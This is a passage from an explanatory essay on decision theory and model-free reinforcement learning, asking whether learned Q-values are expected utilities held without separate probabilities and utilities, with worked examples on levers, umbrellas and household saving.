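# Does model-free reinforcement learning store expected utilities without separate probabilities and utilities?

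## What does it mean to hold probabilities and utilities separately?

Decision theory studies how an agent should combine its beliefs and desires to make a choice when it doesn't know what will happen. Its central quantity is the expected utility of an action, which is the average goodness of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A person calculating this by hand needs a probability and a utility for each outcome. Some methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, seem to need neither. A program using such a method tries an action many times, keeps a running estimate of how well things went afterwards, and uses that estimate the next time it has to choose.

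So two systems could make the same choices but store different things. One could hold a belief about what is likely and an evaluation of what is good, and combine them, while the other holds only the combined figure. People can mean several things when they say a system has probabilities and utilities, so it helps to settle the meaning before asking which description fits a brain or a trained artificial network.

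### Expected utility

Suppose that an action A would lead to outcome O₁ if the world is in state S₁, to outcome O₂ if the world is in state S₂, and so on. Write P(Sᵢ) for the agent's degree of belief, or credence, that the world is in state Sᵢ, and U(Oᵢ) for the utility of the outcome, a number for how much the agent wants it. Then

EU(A) = P(S₁) · U(O₁) + P(S₂) · U(O₂) + … + P(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ)

The orthodox rule is to choose an action whose expected utility no other available action exceeds.

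The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has the example of a walker who wonders whether to bring an umbrella. With some invented utilities filled in, and a credence of 0.3 in rain, her problem looks like this:

| | No rain (0.7) | Rain (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | very comfortable stroll (10) | miserable wet stroll (0) |
| Take the umbrella | comfortable stroll (8) | comfortable stroll (8) |

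Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 8, so she takes it. If a better forecast lowers her credence in rain to 0.1, the expected utility of leaving it rises to 9, so she leaves it (her choice changes at a credence of 0.2). She would also leave it if her credence stayed at 0.3 but she minded getting wet less. If getting wet had a utility of 5 instead of 0, leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 8.5. Her beliefs and her tastes can change independently, and a change in either can reverse her choice.

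The word "expected" is slightly misleading, since no stroll in the table is worth 7. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a forager who is 80 per cent confident that a mushroom is edible and 20 per cent confident that it is a death cap. If a good meal is worth +1 and death −100, eating the mushroom has an expected utility of −19.2, compared with −1 for staying hungry. Neither outcome of eating it is worth −19.2. The figure is a probability-weighted average, and a certain outcome worth −19.2 would have the same expected utility.

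### Where the numbers come from

To give meaning to a number like the 8 assigned to a comfortable stroll, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring utility with lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday. That ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, someone offers you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusts the odds until you have no preference between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That is 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative distances between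 utilities are not.

Utility in this sense is a record of preferences among gambles and has no fixed connection with pleasure or money. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on Bayesian decision theory notes that a person may assign higher utility to an outcome that will leave her much less happy, for instance because she thinks it is fair.

The lottery method assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility, and von Neumann and Morgenstern found conditions under which we can treat them as if they do. The agent must be able to rank any two lotteries (completeness), and her ranking must have no cycles (transitivity). Whenever she ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be as good to her as B (continuity). If she likes B at least as much as A, mixing each with the same third option in the same proportion must not reverse her preference (independence). They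 proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as she does.

These conditions rule out some choices that people actually make. In a version of a puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais, one ticket is drawn from a hundred. You can choose a sure $2,400, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of the tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. If the $2,400 that both options pay on the same 66 tickets is replaced with nothing, the choice is between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many people choose the chance of $2,500. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34 · U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 · U($2,500) + 0.01 · U($0), and the second requires the opposite.

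Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, but in most decisions people have to rely on their own opinions, as a mountaineer considering a summit attempt does about the weather. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), covered such cases by deriving the probabilities from preferences as well. Suppose you would rather win a prize on heads than win the same prize on tails, and how the coin lands makes no difference to how much you want the prize. Then you presumably think heads is more likely. Savage set out axioms for preferences over a very rich set of such options and proved that anyone who satisfies them ranks options by expected utility, using a probability function and a utility function determined by those preferences. The probability function is unique, though under weaker axioms several pairs of probability and utility functions may fit the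 same preferences.

*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* contrasts "naive" decision theory with the standard theory. Naive decision theory starts from probabilities and utilities and calculates what to prefer. The standard theory starts from rational preferences and constructs the probabilities and utilities from them. Under the standard theory, a theorist can therefore supply both after the agent has chosen, which leaves open whether anything in the agent corresponds to them.

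### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each step in reinforcement learning, a learner is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The reward is a single number. In a game of Go, it might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. A state here is the situation in which the learner has to act, such as a grey morning at the front door. In the umbrella table, "state" instead meant the unknown part of the world, rain or no rain, which reinforcement learning treats as part of what may happen next.

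A learner that cared only about the next reward would play Go badly, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the total of future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and a win arrives as the third reward after two zeros, the return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the learner acts: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. From these pieces comes the quantity that matters most for comparison with decision theory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the action-value function, and most people call its entries Q-values:

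Qπ(s, a) = the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards

A Q-value therefore depends on later behaviour as well as the action. For example, a bold opening in Go may be worth much more to a player who can follow it up than to one who cannot.

In a problem that ends after one step, a Q-value clearly resembles an expected utility. Suppose that the walker's comfort is her reward and that it rains on 30 per cent of grey mornings. Then the Q-value of leaving the umbrella on a grey morning is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, the same sum as before. But the 0.3 is now the actual frequency of rain on grey mornings rather than the walker's credence, and the definition of a Q-value leaves open whether the learner has any opinion about that frequency.

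There are two broad ways to obtain a Q-value. Model-based learning acquires a model of the environment, meaning the probabilities with which one state follows another and the rewards available, and computes values from it when a choice is due. A model-based walker stores the probability 0.3 and the rewards 10, 8 and 0, and calculates the value of each option as she is about to leave. Model-free learning does without such a model. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the usual case, in which the algorithm has no prior knowledge of the transition probabilities and works from sampled experiences, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. After enough mornings, a model-free walker has a value near 7 for leaving the umbrella behind and a value near 8 for taking it, and she can choose using only those two values.

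### Describable, decodable, used

Someone who says that the model-free walker has a probability of rain might be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

The most modest claim is that an agent's choices can be described by a probability function and a utility function, meaning that some pair of these functions exists under which she always picks the option with the higher expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage concern this claim, which is only about behaviour.

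One might instead mean that the probability and the utility are decodable. An outside observer with access to her internal states, such as her neurons or a network's activations, could work out how likely rain is and how much she minds it. This is a stronger claim than the one about behaviour, because it concerns what is inside her. But the observer may be doing much of the computation that separates the probability from the utility.

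The strongest claim is that an agent uses both the probability and the utility in her own computation. "Separate representation" means that she has one state for the probability and another for the utility, that either can change without the other, and that she decides by multiplying them and adding up the products.

A machine can compare expected utilities without holding probabilities and utilities separately. For example, a cabinet might contain a printed card that lists a few hundred options that depend on the weather, with one number beside each. Leaving the umbrella has a 7 and taking it has an 8. A bet that yields a prize worth 10 if it rains, and nothing of value otherwise, has a 3, while the same prize for certain has a 10. An engineer calculated the numbers from a 0.3 probability of rain and a table of utilities, printed the card and threw her notes away. When someone presses the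 buttons for two options, the mechanism compares their numbers and lights a lamp beside the larger.

The cabinet's choices all agree with expected utility at a 0.3 chance of rain, so the probability is describable. It is also decodable, because an observer who opens the cabinet and knows what the options are can recover it by dividing the 3 by the 10. But the mechanism only compares finished numbers, without dividing them or multiplying a probability by a utility. If the forecast changed to 0.1, a machine that used a probability would need only one adjustment to correct every choice that depends on rain, whereas someone would have to reprint the cabinet's card line by line.

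Philosophers have made the same point about people. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that one can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now expects a certain plan to endanger Irene Adler, and wants her endangered, but still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate the objection that such a mind is impossible. They answer that ruling it out requires an assumption about how preferences are tied to beliefs and desires, which the theorem doesn't supply. They conclude that we can learn little about Holmes's "actual decision-making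 algorithm" from the existence of the representation.

The choice of representation is also open to question. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000; online 2022), points out that preferences that can be described using probabilities can also be described using degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes the expected utility framework. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* adds that some rival representations are different ways of saying the same thing, while others determine the same preferences but differ psychologically. We cannot choose between representations of the second kind from behaviour alone.

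The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes the logical point but replies that if an agent's choices fit expected utility across a wide range of cases, the best explanation may well be that she has those beliefs and desires and acts on them. I think most people reason this way about their friends, which seems fair when nothing is known about the inner workings. The argument is much weaker when someone can inspect the mechanism. The code of a simple model-free program provides a rival explanation of the same choices, which is that the program stored averages and picked the largest. A brain is a harder case, because its choices can fit both explanations and nobody has the code.

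A brain or a network can use probabilities without containing explicit numbers such as 0.3. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that current theories of how the brain might carry out probabilistic inference agree that neural states could encode probabilities implicitly, without listing them one by one. A pattern of firing across many cells would be enough, provided that it could vary independently of whatever encodes the utilities and that the decision depended on both together.

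The dispute over model-free learning is mainly about whether the brain uses separate probabilities and utilities to make choices. Someone who thinks the brain stores only expected utilities denies that it chooses by multiplying a separately stored probability and utility. She can still accept that an economist might fit a probability function and a utility function to the animal's choices, and even that an electrode might pick up a signal that tracks the chance of reward.

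## How can a learner know expected utilities without knowing probabilities?

A learner can find out what a gamble is worth on average by taking it many times and keeping track of the results. Suppose a machine has two levers. Lever A pays 10 coins with probability 0.3, lever B pays 5 coins with probability 0.6, and otherwise they pay nothing. Anyone who knew these figures could work out that A yields 0.3 × 10 = 3 coins per pull on average, and that B yields 0.6 × 5 = 3. The learner doesn't know them, so it pulls the levers, observes the payouts and stores one number for each lever.

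### The running average

The obvious number to store is the average payoff so far, and the learner can keep this up to date without remembering every payoff. If V is the average of the first n − 1 payoffs from a lever, and r is the payoff on pull n, the new average is

((n − 1)V + r) / n = V + (1/n)(r − V)

This is the old average plus a fraction of the gap between the new payoff and the old average. Replacing 1/n with a learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, gives the basic update of model-free learning:

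V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces V. The difference r − V is a prediction error, which is positive when the payoff is higher than V and negative when it is lower.

Suppose that V starts at 0, α is 0.1, and the first ten pulls of lever A give rewards of 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 10 and 0. Each pull moves V a tenth of the way towards the reward received. V stays at 0 for two pulls and rises to 1 with the first win. Three losses take it down to 0.73, and the last four pulls take it to 1.66, 1.49, 2.34 and 2.11.

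To see where this ends up, consider the average change in V from one pull. On 30 per cent of pulls the change is α(10 − V), and on the other 70 per cent it is α(0 − V), so

average change = 0.3 · α(10 − V) + 0.7 · α(0 − V) = α(3 − V)

The average change is positive when V is below 3, negative when V is above 3, and zero when V is 3. For lever B, the average change is 0.6 · α(5 − V) + 0.4 · α(0 − V), which is also α(3 − V). So both values settle around 3.

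The learner never uses the 0.3 from this analysis. It updates V on each pull using only the payoff, the old V and the learning rate. Wins have a weight of 0.3 in the long-run average because 30 per cent of the updates are wins. Probability affects V through the sampling, so a distorted sample would distort V. If an experimenter hid half of the losses from the learner, wins would make up 0.3/0.65, or 46 per cent, of the pulls it saw, and V would settle around 4.6.

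With a constant learning rate, V never stops changing. At α = 0.1, the values of levers A and B fluctuate around 3 with standard deviations of about 1.05 and 0.56, respectively. At α = 0.01, the standard deviations fall to about 0.32 and 0.17, but the learner needs roughly ten times as many pulls to get near 3.

Apart from these fluctuations, the learner stores the same number for both levers. It would also store 3 for a lever that paid 3 coins every time, or 300 coins on one pull in a hundred. To tell A from B, it would have to store something else, such as a running average of the squared payoffs, which would settle around 0.3 × 100 = 30 for A and 0.6 × 25 = 15 for B. Dividing these by 3 gives the payoffs, 10 and 5, and dividing 3 by each payoff gives the probabilities. This works because each lever has only one nonzero payoff. Distributional reinforcement learning methods store more about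 the spread of returns, but the basic update keeps only the mean.

### Rewards that come later

Most decisions have consequences several steps later. Suppose the learner now starts in a hall with a button. Half the time, the button opens a door to a room with lever A, which the learner pulls once. Otherwise, it opens a door to an empty room. The hall itself gives no reward.

The learner could wait until each run is over and average the returns. Ahilan (2023), in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this approach, the Monte Carlo method, with temporal-difference learning, in which the learner updates after every step. It uses the stored value of the state it has just reached as a stand-in for all the rewards still to come:

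V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state it has left, s′ is the state it has reached and γ is the discount factor. The expression in square brackets is the reward prediction error.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a first win has just raised the lever room's value from 0 to 1. The next time the learner goes from the hall into that room, the hall's value rises from 0 to 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.09, before the learner has touched the lever again. After many runs, the lever room's value is about 3 and the empty room's is 0, so the hall's value settles around 0.9 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.35. That value depends on the chance of the right door, the chance of a win, the size of the payoff and the discount, but the learner has no separate figure for any of the first three.

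The two methods can produce different values from the same experience. Suppose that, early on, the learner has gone from the hall to the lever room only once, and won nothing. It has also started nine runs in the lever room and won three of them. The Monte Carlo method gives the hall a value of 0, because the only run that began there returned 0. A temporal-difference learner that replayed these records repeatedly would give the lever room a value of 3, based on three wins in ten pulls, and the hall a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

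A model-based learner would also arrive at 2.7. It would estimate from the records that the hall always leads to the lever room and that the lever produces a reward three times in ten, then calculate the value from those estimates. More generally, as Ahilan explains, one-step temporal-difference learning converges to the values implied by whichever Markov model best fits the data. (In a Markov model, what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) The temporal-difference learner reaches these values without building the model.

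### Learning which action to take

The value of a room doesn't tell the learner which lever to pull when it gets there. For that it needs Q-values, and Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way to learn them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

The "max" is the highest stored value among the actions b available in the next state. If the action ends the run, there is no next state, and the rule reduces to the running average. A learner that can pull either lever would therefore have a Q-value of about 3 for each.

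Taking the maximum assumes that the learner will choose its best action from then on, which may be false while it is still experimenting. Suppose that the lever room contains lever A and a dud that never gives a reward, and that the learner picks a lever at random on one visit in ten. It will then pull the dud on 5 per cent of visits, but Q-learning still values entering the room at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A related method called SARSA uses the value of the action that the learner actually takes next, and settles around 0.9 × 0.95 × 3 = 2.57. Both figures are expected returns, but for different policies.

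Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-values converge with probability 1 to the expected returns of the best policy. Their theorem covers a world with finitely many states and actions, in which the probabilities of the next state and the average reward depend only on the current state and action. Rewards must be bounded, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. Without this last condition, a learner that always takes the action with the higher value might pull lever A once, win nothing, win on lever B, and never pull A again, even if A sometimes paid a thousand coins.

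The remaining conditions require the learning rate to shrink, but not too fast. For each state and action, the learning rates must add up to infinity, while their squares must add up to a finite number. Rates that shrink like 1/n meet both conditions. A constant rate of 0.1 fails the second, which is why V kept fluctuating around 3. Rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fail the first. With those rates, the learner's starting guess permanently keeps half its weight, so a learner that started at 0 would on average end up at 1.5 for each lever instead of 3.

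Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The paper also proves convergence for a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates values as weighted sums of features. But the Q-learning theorem describes only what happens in the limit, for a learner with a separate table entry for each state and action. Watkins and Dayan point out that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways. Most modern systems use large neural networks because a table would be too big, and these networks have weaker guarantees.

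### The deck of cards

The proof by Watkins and Dayan also helps show how a value can depend on probabilities the learner doesn't have. They imagine writing each experience on a card and stacking the cards with the newest on top. The bottom card has the learner's starting values.

In the game they describe for lever A alone, a player takes the top card and tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, she collects the payoff written on the card, and the game ends. On tails, she discards the card and moves on to the next one. If she reaches the bottom card, she collects the starting value.

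With the ten pulls listed earlier and α at 0.1, her chance of ending on a winning card is 0.09 for the ninth pull, 0.073 for the seventh and 0.048 for the third. These add up to 0.211. Since a win is worth 10 and every other card is worth 0, the game has an expected payoff of 2.11, the same value the learner had stored after ten pulls.

In a world with several states, the player who gets heads collects the reward, moves to the next state recorded on the card, and continues with the older cards. Watkins and Dayan proved that at every stage of learning, the learner's Q-values are the best expected returns available in this game. They also proved that the game's probabilities and average rewards converge to the real ones as the deck grows.

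The stored 2.11 is therefore a probability-weighted average, with a probability of 0.211 for a win. But the deck exists only in the proof. The learner threw away each experience after using it, and it stores neither the 0.211 nor the 10.

Watkins and Dayan observe that a learner that kept its old experiences and replayed them endlessly would make the same choices as one that estimated a model from those experiences and planned with it. They see a continuum between learning with a model and learning without one. How far a system is from having a model depends partly on how much of its past experience it keeps and reuses.

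### When is an average reward an expected utility?

The learner's 3 for each lever is an average number of coins. It is an expected utility only if every coin is worth as much to the learner as the one before. Suppose instead that the utility of x coins is √x, so that 10 coins are worth about 3.16 and 5 coins are worth about 2.24. Then

EU(A) = 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95
EU(B) = 0.6 × √5 ≈ 1.34

and B is clearly better. In coins, A is as good as a certain 0.9 and B is as good as a certain 1.8. A learner that averages coins will miss this difference entirely. A learner that takes the square root of each payoff before averaging, using V ← V + α(√r − V), will settle around 0.95 and 1.34 and choose B. It still needs no probabilities.

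Whether a model-free value is an expected utility therefore depends on what the reward signal measures. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide a full model of a task into three parts: the probabilities of moving between situations, the outcomes found in each situation (such as a food pellet at the end of a maze), and the utility of each outcome (such as how much a hungry rat wants the pellet). They note that reinforcement learning usually merges the last two, so that each situation comes with a reward. Someone or something has already evaluated the outcome before the learner starts averaging. In an artificial system this is usually the designer, who decides that a win at Go is worth +1.

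The square-root learner has a utility function in the sense that it applies one to each payoff as it arrives, but it uses the function only while learning. When it chooses between the levers, it just compares 0.95 with 1.34, so a later change in its tastes would not change either number.

A learner can use a running average in place of probabilities only when the event repeats, whereas an agent can have a credence about an event that happens only once. For example, a mountaineer who has never tried a certain summit has no past payoffs from that climb to average.

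### Adding up utilities, or taking the utility of the sum

With several rewards in a row, there is a further choice about where to apply the utility function. Suppose that one option yields four rewards of 1 and another yields a single reward of 9, and ignore discounting. The results are:

| | Four rewards of 1 | One reward of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the utility of each reward | √1 + √1 + √1 + √1 = 4 | √9 = 3 |
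| Take the utility of the total | √4 = 2 | √9 = 3 |

The first rule favours the four small rewards and the second favours the single large one. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on what the rewards are. If they are meals on different days, it makes sense to add up how good each meal is, since nine meals on Monday don't make up for three days without food. If they are payments into an account that the owner will spend from later, it makes sense to consider how good the total is.

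Temporal-difference learning and Q-learning are built for sums, so they fit the first rule directly. They can also handle the second if the learner tracks the total it has received so far and treats each increase in the utility of that total as its reward. For the four rewards of 1, those increases are 1, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27, which add up to 2. But the running total then becomes part of the state, so the learner has many more values to learn. For example, it needs separate values for being in the lever room with nothing and being there with 50 coins.

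Adding up utilities also makes their zero point matter, although it is arbitrary in a single gamble. Suppose that the option with the single reward ends after one step and the other lasts for four. Subtracting 1 from the utility of each reward lowers the longer option's total from 4 to 0 and the shorter option's from 3 to 2, which reverses the choice. Someone who adds up utilities over runs of different lengths therefore needs a fixed zero, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't provide.

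With an exponential utility function, the learner doesn't need to keep a running total. Suppose the utility of a total G is −e^(−βG), where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the learner avoids risk. If the learner already has c coins, every option's utility is multiplied by the same factor, e^(−βc), so the best option stays the same. With β at 0.1, lever A is as good as a guaranteed 2.10 coins and lever B is as good as a guaranteed 2.69, however many coins the learner already has.

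Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, replace the plain expected return with an objective of this kind because ordinary reinforcement learning is sensitive to noise and to small changes in the system it controls. *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002) proves that a version of Q-learning for such problems converges with probability 1.

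A cruder option is to subtract a penalty for variance from the average payoff. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) explain in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* that this approximates an exponential utility function. Lever A's payoffs have a variance of 21 and lever B's have a variance of 6. With a penalty of 0.05 per unit of variance, A is worth 3 − 1.05 = 1.95 and B is worth 3 − 0.3 = 2.70, which is close to the 2.10 and 2.69 above. Mahajan and Seymour object that this method penalizes unexpectedly good results as much as unexpectedly bad ones.

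### Learning more from bad surprises than from good ones

A learner can avoid risk without any utility function or variance estimate. All it needs is a different learning rate for positive and negative prediction errors:

V ← V + α⁺(r − V) if r is above V
V ← V + α⁻(r − V) if r is below V

Suppose that α⁺ is 0.05 and α⁻ is 0.1, so that disappointments count double. V settles where the upward and downward pushes balance. For lever A this happens when

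0.3 × 0.05 × (10 − V) = 0.7 × 0.1 × V

which gives V ≈ 1.76. For lever B the equation is 0.6 × 0.05 × (5 − V) = 0.4 × 0.1 × V, which gives V ≈ 2.14. A lever that paid 3 coins every time would still get a value of 3, because once V reaches 3 there are no more errors of either kind. So this learner ranks the certain 3 above B, and B above A, although all three yield the same average. With the two rates swapped, A would settle around 4.62 and B at 3.75, and the learner would seek risk instead.

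These values can also be written as payoffs multiplied by altered probabilities. The 1.76 for lever A is 10 × 0.176, as though the chance of a win were 0.176 instead of 0.3. The 2.14 for lever B is 5 × 0.429, as though the chance were 0.429 instead of 0.6. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* covers a wider family of methods that apply a utility function to the prediction error rather than to the reward. This transforms both the rewards and the probabilities. With suitable functions, the resulting choices share key features with prospect theory (Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people decide under risk), such as different attitudes to gains and losses.

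The learner with unequal rates does not maximise the expectation of any hidden utility function, as two further pairs of levers show. In the first pair, one lever pays 7 every time and the other pays 10 with probability 0.8. At the same learning rates, their values are 7 and 6.67, so the learner chooses the certain 7. The second pair has the same payoffs, each with a quarter of the chance of winning. The lever that pays 7 with probability 0.25 has a value of 1, and the one that pays 10 with probability 0.2 has a value of 1.11, so the learner chooses the 10.

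No utility function fits both choices. If we set U(0) to 0, the first choice requires U(7) to be greater than 0.8 · U(10). The second requires 0.25 · U(7) to be less than 0.2 · U(10), so U(7) must be less than 0.8 · U(10). This is the same kind of conflict as in Allais's puzzle, and the two choices together violate the independence condition. The learner gets stable numbers from experience and uses them to choose between risky options, but they are not expected utilities of the payoffs.

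People may learn in a similar way. In *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (Niv, Edlund and colleagues, 2012), volunteers learned about a set of symbols by trial and error, without being told the payoffs. One symbol always paid 20 cents, and another was equally likely to pay 40 cents or nothing. With the learning rates above, the sure symbol would have a value of 20 and the risky one a value of 13.3.

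Mahajan and Seymour report that Niv and colleagues fitted three models to the choices: ordinary temporal-difference learning, a model that applied a curved utility function to the payoffs, and a model with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors. The third fitted best, and the volunteers who avoided risk more tended to have higher learning rates for negative errors. The study compared only three models on one simple task with small sums of money, so it doesn't rule out that people also use a utility function, especially for larger sums or when someone tells them the odds.

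### A household that doesn't know its chances of unemployment

Kaplowitz (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, applies these ideas to an economic decision. Each quarter, a simulated household has an income of 1 if employed and about 0.47 if not, and it decides how much to spend and save. An employed household has a 6 per cent chance of being unemployed in the next quarter, and an unemployed one has a 61 per cent chance of remaining unemployed. In the standard economic model, the household knows these probabilities and calculates the best plan from them. Kaplowitz's household knows neither the probabilities nor the form of the income process.

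It does know its own utility function. Spending an amount c in a quarter has a utility of log(c). For everything after the current quarter, it relies on a small neural network that estimates the expected value of the future, EV, from the household's current income and the savings it will carry forward. It chooses the level of savings that maximises

log(c) + β · EV(income, savings)

where β is now the discount factor, about 0.97 per quarter, and c is whatever it doesn't save. When the next quarter's income arrives, the household compares the best value it can now achieve with the value the network predicted, and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

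This household holds the utility of today's spending explicitly and uses it when choosing, but its network's output combines the utilities of future spending with the probabilities of future income. The probabilities also had some influence at the start, because Kaplowitz first trained the network to reproduce the solution for a household that knows them. The simulation therefore shows how experience changes an expected value that was initially correct, rather than how a household could learn one from nothing.

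Unemployment makes the future look worse than the network predicted. The correction lowers EV most near the household's current savings and less at higher levels, so the curve of EV against savings becomes steeper and more bent. The slope of this curve is the value of an extra unit of savings. At the best plan, 1/c equals β times the slope, so the household spends less when the curve is steeper.

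Because the curve flattens as savings grow, the household spends part of a windfall. If the curve were a straight line, an extra unit of savings would always be worth the same, and the household would save the whole windfall. The sharper the bend, the more of the windfall it spends, so a spell of unemployment can make a household spend less in general but spend a larger share of an unexpected payment.

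Kaplowitz simulated 50 households for 50 quarters and compared them with two findings about real ones. Peter Ganong and colleagues had found that during the COVID-19 recession, unemployed households with low previous savings spent 53 per cent of extra benefits, compared with 29 per cent for those with high savings. The simulated figures were 50 and 34 per cent. Ulrike Malmendier and Leslie Sheng Shen had found that people who have lived through more unemployment spend less, even when their current income and wealth are the same as other people's. The simulated households did this too, but the effect was only about a tenth as large. (The two figures are hard to compare, because the simulation is quarterly and the survey data came every two years.)

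The match with the first finding also depends on when the households are divided by savings. The low-savings group spent a noticeably larger share of the payment when households were divided at the start or after 5 or 10 quarters, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero when they were divided after 15 quarters or later.

Kaplowitz also modelled a pessimistic household that has explicit probabilities. It overestimates the chances of becoming and staying unemployed, by a factor of 1.5 before rescaling, and calculates the best plan exactly. Like the learning household after unemployment, it spent less in general, but it spent a smaller share of a windfall, whereas the learning household spent a larger share. So a bad experience can change learned values in a way that this kind of pessimism about probabilities doesn't reproduce. Kaplowitz tried only one set of mistaken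 beliefs, and a more complicated set might reproduce the change.

In a simulation of 240 quarters, the household's behaviour drifted away from the rational plan and then mostly returned to it. The theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply here, because the household uses a neural network instead of a table and its learning rate shrinks like 1/√n, slightly too slowly to meet the condition on squares. Kaplowitz mentions a practical drawback of this kind of model. Economists can ask real people how likely they think they are to lose their jobs, but they can't use the answers to calibrate the simulated household, because it has no clear belief about unemployment to compare them with.

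## What do Gershman and Daw argue?

In 2012 the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw published "Perception, Action and Utility: The Tangled Skein", a chapter in *Principles of Brain Dynamics*. People cite it for the idea that a brain may choose as a model-free learner does, by comparing stored expected utilities. This idea could mean that the brain has no separate probabilities and utilities, that it can make some choices without them, or that it has both but its mechanisms mix them. The first claim needs far more evidence than the other two.

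The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, recommends the chapter for evidence that brains use some of the shortcuts AI researchers have found. Other researchers cite it for the standard principle that an agent should maximise expected utility. Neither citation implies that Gershman and Daw accept the blanket claim.

Gershman's teaching also keeps the two ingredients apart. Gershman, in *Reverse engineering the brain*, an introductory lecture, writes the expected utility of a policy as a sum, over every combination of signal x, action a, hidden state s and reward r, of

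p(x) · π(a|x) · p(s|x) · p(r|s, a) · u(r)

The agent sees a signal x, forms a belief p(s|x) about the hidden state s, and acts. The utility u(r) is how much it values the reward r. *Decision theory, reinforcement learning, and the brain* (Dayan and Daw, 2008) describes an experiment in which monkeys watch a screen of dots, only some of which move in the same direction. The screen is the signal, and that direction is the hidden state.

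For the walker with the umbrella, the signal could be the cloud. Suppose that 60 per cent of mornings have light cloud and the rest have dark cloud:

| | Light cloud | Dark cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility of leaving the umbrella | 9 | 4 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 8 | 8 |

Her best policy, taking the umbrella only under dark cloud, has an expected utility of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6. She could follow it either by combining a chance of rain with her utilities each morning or by storing the four values in the last two rows.

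Following the vision scientist David Marr, Gershman distinguishes the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. The formula describes the problem, which a brain could solve with an algorithm that has no entry for p(s|x) or u(r). Someone can therefore accept the formula and still deny that the brain represents probabilities and utilities separately. Daw's 2005 paper with Niv and Dayan also lists probabilities and utilities separately. Neither Gershman nor Daw claims that brains never use separate probabilities and utilities.

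### The argument in steps

The following reconstruction draws on Gershman's lecture, Schwarz's textbook and work by the philosopher David Spurrett. The premises are not quotations from the 2012 chapter.

1. A good choice is one with the highest expected utility. This concerns which action the agent picks, and leaves open how it picks.
2. Calculating expected utilities from probabilities and utilities takes time and memory.
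3. An agent can learn values from rewards instead. If the rewards measure utility and similar situations recur often enough, the values approach expected utilities, although the agent stores neither ingredient.
4. Brains learn at least some values in this way.
5. Therefore, brains can make some choices by comparing stored expected utilities, without using separate probabilities and utilities.

The conditions in the third premise are easy to forget. For example, *Dark control*, a paper that models a network of brain regions as a reinforcement learner, equates a Q-value with the expected utility of an action, which is correct only if the reward measures utility. The fourth premise is empirical, and the best-known evidence for it comes from recordings of dopamine neurons.

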